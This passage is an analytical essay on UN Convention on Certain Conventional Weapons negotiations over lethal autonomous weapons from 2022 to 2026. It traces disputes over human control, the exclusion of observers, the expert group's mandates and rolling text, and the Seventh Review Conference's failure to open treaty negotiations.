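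Austria, Cuba and Ecuador wanted the prohibition to also cover weapons that are not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States opposed the addition because these terms do not appear in existing IHL, and Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence. The group settled on a formulation that Boulanin calls "rather tautological". Under the draft, a commander with a radar-hunting munition, for example, would have had to ask whether anybody could anticipate and control its effects. The adopted wording drops that test and leaves the commander to rely on their own state's reading of IHL. It also covers only use, whereas the draft covered deployment too.

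The United States and the United Kingdom, which had already adopted such principles at home, most strongly resisted the requirement that systems be predictable and explainable. The US Department of Defense has counted traceability and reliability among its principles for military AI since 2020. Both countries argued that the principles did not belong in the report because they were not grounded in IHL, and Israel and Russia wanted them out for the same reason. Austria and Mexico replied that nobody should use IHL to block new requirements, since the purpose of the CCW is to continue codifying that law.

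The American and British position may be consistent, because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes, while a requirement agreed at the UN might later count as evidence of a legal obligation. But Austria and Mexico have the stronger argument about what the group can do. If it could write down only what IHL already contains, it could never propose a protocol that added anything, and the parties have gone beyond existing law before, in the protocol on blinding lasers.

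The United States and the United Kingdom also argued that IHL does not require anyone to be "in a position to interrupt" a weapon, and that requiring this would hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons. They have a point, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. However, the draft required this only where feasible and only as far as compliance with IHL made it necessary, so it would hardly have outlawed every weapon that operators cannot recall. The two governments proposed wording closer to the existing rule of precautions in attack.

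The passages on accountability and risk were cut most heavily, and only the part on training survived. Russia said these matters were for states to decide and did not need to be standardised. India criticised the language on attributing responsibility and opposed the mechanism for investigating incidents. The draft had also asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily, and to consider ethics reviews during development. It left each state to set up these procedures and created no international body to supervise them, which weakens Russia's objection.

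The group also failed to agree on its next task. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted the new mandate to start treaty negotiations. The United States thought the current mandate was flexible enough and not yet exhausted. It and a few others also questioned Damico's "single set of measures". The group therefore left the decision on the mandate to the annual meeting in November.

### Why "human" disappeared before "control"

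After several revisions and informal consultations, the group replaced the passage on interrupting a weapon with a more abstract sentence: "Control . . . is needed to uphold compliance with international law". An earlier version had "human" before "control". Austria deplored the deletion, but according to Boulanin this compromise kept any explicit reference to control in the text.

The May draft had not contained "human control" either, so "human" was presumably added during the revisions and then removed. Boulanin does not name the states that insisted on removing it. Canada, Israel and the United States had opposed "human control" as a legal standard in 2021, and similar reluctance may have contributed to the removal. Without the word "human", a state could argue that technical safeguards inside the weapon, such as software that aborts an attack, are enough control. Supporters of human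 control could answer that the sentence ties control to proportionality and precautions, which in their view only people can judge. States probably agreed on the wording because it allows both readings. The question stayed open after 2023. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) again contains "human judgement and control" and refers to effects that users can adequately anticipate and control.

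### Observers in and out of the room

In both years Russia tried to keep civil society out of the last stage of the talks. On the evening of 29 July 2022, it sought to exclude non-governmental organisations on the grounds that the interpreters had left and the meeting had moved to another room. Canada, Costa Rica, Pakistan, South Africa, the United States and six others defended the organisations' presence. Acheson points out that such organisations had also attended the late meetings of 2018 and 2019, which were public even without interpretation. Damico upheld the previous day's ruling that they could stay.

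In May 2023 Damico ruled the other way. On Friday the 19th the group excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). Many states objected, and campaigners cited the same precedents as the year before. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* reports that the remaining delegations settled the final report in talks that lasted until one in the morning. The final report dates its adoption to Friday and lists the observers as participants without mentioning their exclusion.

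Damico may have judged that the group would otherwise end without a report, though this is a guess. But the ruling also kept outsiders from seeing what each delegation gave up in the final hours. The issue came up again in 2024, when the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 pressed for civil society to take part. Reaching Critical Will reported that the next chair then announced that observers could attend the August session as they had in March.

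### Two readings of the 2023 report

The ICRC and the campaigners mostly criticised the same passages. The ICRC regretted that the group had not agreed on a clear understanding of autonomous weapons, which left the scope of its conclusions "unsettled". It also found the prohibition too narrow to address the ethical concerns, although the group had recognised that ethics should guide its work. Stop Killer Robots called the same prohibition "a meaningless tautology" and complained that the report did not explain what control requires.

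Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, adds that caveats such as "when necessary, states should" turn commitments into suggestions. Acheson also argues that the report does not oblige a state to refrain from developing or using a weapon, even if a national review finds that the law would prohibit its use. Acheson is right about development but goes too far on use, because the report rules out using weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

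"Meaningless" describes the prohibition better than it describes the whole report. In 2023 the group agreed on language about control and about limits on targets, time and area, after failing to agree on a single sentence about either in 2022. Boulanin finds that the conclusions, though much slimmer than Damico intended, still reflected the spirit of the two-tier approach. The ICRC's point about scope is the more serious criticism, because without a characterisation of autonomous weapons a state can accept every limit in the report and then deny that the limits cover its own weapon. The text also falls short of what some of its most cautious negotiators had offered, since the US-led group's draft articles would have prohibited certain designs as well as certain uses.

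## The November 2023 mandate and what it produced by 2026

The expert group had left the decision on its next task to the parties' annual meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023. On the first day of that meeting, Russia objected to the usual participation of observers. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists 22 delegations that defended the practice, including Japan and the United States. After a full day of debate, Russia had accepted none of the proposals from the chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, so the delegations worked in informal mode. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) mentions only that the parties could not agree to confirm the rules of procedure, and does not name Russia.

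On the last day, observers had to leave the room. States discussed the mandate only behind closed doors, partly after hours. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who proposed which words and have to judge the mandate by its text.

### What the mandate asked for

| | Mandate of November 2022 | Mandate of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", plus other measures |
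| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus |
| Report goes to | The next annual meeting | The Seventh Review Conference |
| Meeting time | Ten days in 2023 | Ten days every year |
| Chair | Damico | A representative of the Eastern European Group |

The main change is the word "instrument", which the United States had resisted in 2021 because it saw the word as hinting at a treaty. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" met that objection, since an instrument can also be a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Supporters of a treaty could now draft wording that would fit a protocol, and the mandate still mentioned the convention's existing protocols as an example. But the group was to formulate only "elements" of an instrument, and the reference to other measures allowed results unrelated to any instrument.

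In May 2023 Damico had proposed that the group develop "a single set of measures". The adopted wording is weaker because it does not require a single text, so the group could in principle have listed rival options again, as it did in 2022. But it also mentions an instrument, which Damico's phrase did not, and in that respect it is stronger.

States could read this compromise in different ways. The group's next chair called it a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the Kingdom of the Netherlands for consultations under a General Assembly resolution. *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that interpretations already differed at the first session in March 2024. Varella and Acheson thought the caveats were meant to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". They were right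 that the text did not oblige anyone to negotiate, but the group did work under it on a common draft for two years.

Under the mandate, the group was to finish its work "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference. The mandate does not name 2026, so that deadline comes from the date of the conference. The parties scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November 2026 only a year beforehand, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group missed the preferred date and used nearly all the time it had.

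### Why a Dutch ambassador chaired the group

The parties had given the chair of the expert group to the Eastern European Group, one of the regional groups through which states share out UN posts. But Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, which belongs to the Western group, led the expert group from 2024 to 2026. The parties' 2025 report quotes the mandate without the sentence about the chair and does not explain the change.

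The most likely reason is that the Eastern European Group had no candidate, though this is inferred from what happened with similar posts. The Non-Aligned Movement gave up its right to chair the November 2023 meeting, and the Western group then nominated Villegas, an Argentine. In September 2025 none of the three groups could find a chair for that year's annual meeting. The Eastern European Group also gave up its right to nominate the president of the 2026 review conference. The parties passed that right to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) names a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, as president.

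Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, finds this reluctance unsurprising after years of some states using procedural arguments to prevent substantive debate. The 2025 annual meeting had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

### Whether to leave the CCW

On 1 November 2023, two weeks before the parties agreed on the mandate, the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it but could not block it. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of states and did not open negotiations. States could support the resolution and still want to work in the CCW. The European Union, for example, welcomed the resolution at the November meeting and supported dealing with the subject in the CCW as well.

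States had also begun to meet outside the UN. They held regional or international conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and elsewhere before Austria hosted a larger one in Vienna in April 2024. In November 2023 Costa Rica spoke for the CCW parties that had signed at least one of two regional communiqués on these weapons. These parties wanted a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and described a CCW protocol as one way to get it.

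Varella and Acheson argue that although more than 100 states had called for a treaty, the CCW will not produce one because it cannot even confirm its rules of procedure. They say states should move to a more democratic forum that also lets civil society take part. States have gone outside the CCW before, to conclude the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Supporters of the CCW can cite as a warning that neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

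The case for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the main military powers take part in its expert group. *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, by in den Bosch, makes this argument and calls the new mandate more specific and ambitious than earlier ones. Russia, which opposes new rules, calls the CCW the best possible platform and says that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia can veto any result in the CCW, so critics would expect it to take this position. But Colombia, South Africa and Spain, which all wanted a treaty, also supported work in the CCW.

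The argument for staying in the CCW depends on the major powers being more likely to join a treaty they helped write. Russia and the United States both accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. However, this is a reason to stay only as long as those powers are willing to write any binding rules.

### The rolling text and its two tiers

In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in the second session of 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), lists wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

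The text begins with a characterisation of autonomous weapons, which the 2023 report lacked. An autonomous weapon is a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in these tasks. It still counts if a human has set the target's parameters or uses it only to damage objects. This removes some of the grounds on which a state could have denied that the rules cover its own weapon, although the text allows certain types to be excluded later.

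The first tier repeats the circular ban on using weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but also prohibits using a weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The group had struck a similar test from Damico's draft in 2023. Under the first tier, states also "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

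The second tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

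The radar-hunting munition described earlier could probably satisfy this text, under which states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism such as self-destruction. It is less clear whether the drone that attacks people could. The text does not contain the separate ban on targeting people that Palestine and the ICRC wanted, but one of its recommended measures would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes people.

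In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text, which was then in an earlier version. The list of supporters that Varella printed in November has 44 names. It includes six of the seven European states that had proposed two tiers in 2022 without asking for a treaty. The seventh, the Netherlands, is missing; its ambassador was chairing the group. None of the states behind the US-led draft articles is on the list. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties, which would be enough in a forum that decides by majority vote.

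### What the report of September 2026 kept and lost

The last session opened on 31 August 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch asked delegations to deliver what the mandate required, "nothing less, but also nothing more". Russia accepted the rules of procedure but said its agreement would lapse if non-governmental participants were to "politicise" the work or accuse states. The ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the draft's characterisation, on which all the later provisions depended.

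In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September without the paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, it was dropped because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to go on. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against diluting it further. Canada and the Republic of Korea were ready to accept the text as it stood, and France reminded the others that it was not a treaty.

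The group made further cuts in closed talks. Press accounts of these rely on a *Washington Post* report of 26 September. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and deleted the requirement that these weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that they removed passages on ethics and on human review of the targets that an AI system identifies. Each country reportedly brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

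The *Post* cited documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public statement a few days later supports part of this account. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations had introduced at the last minute.

The deletions matter more because the United States was also revising its domestic rules. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which several of the deleted passages resembled. By late September the government had not published a new version. Other states therefore have less reason to regard national policy as a substitute for an international rule.

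The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch, the chair, presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript. He listed a characterisation, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability, and called the outcome "a monumental result". That is generous, but the group had agreed on a characterisation and on human judgement, after agreeing on neither in 2023.

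The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. Austria argued that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and held that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

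### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. EconoTimes reports that Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, and that the talks became informal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. At mid-week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the campaign's own count of supporters, not the result of a vote. The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open. The United States favoured further work by consensus towards a non-binding instrument, and Russia called restrictions premature.

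The most detailed account of the closed talks comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. In this account, the proposed task changed as follows:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as bracketed alternatives |
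| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", finally "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which are part of the convention's title. Løvold blames both countries in the headline, but in this account the last objections came from Russia, while the United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week.

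As a result, the expert group will continue drafting until 2028. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the conference left the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding. (It dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day, although the talks ran into the early hours of the 21st.) Under the consensus rule, either Russia or the United States can keep the document non-binding.

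Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called this "an empty agreement". That is somewhat too harsh, since the group now has to write the instrument itself, not just elements of one. But the parties have again postponed deciding whether it will be a treaty.
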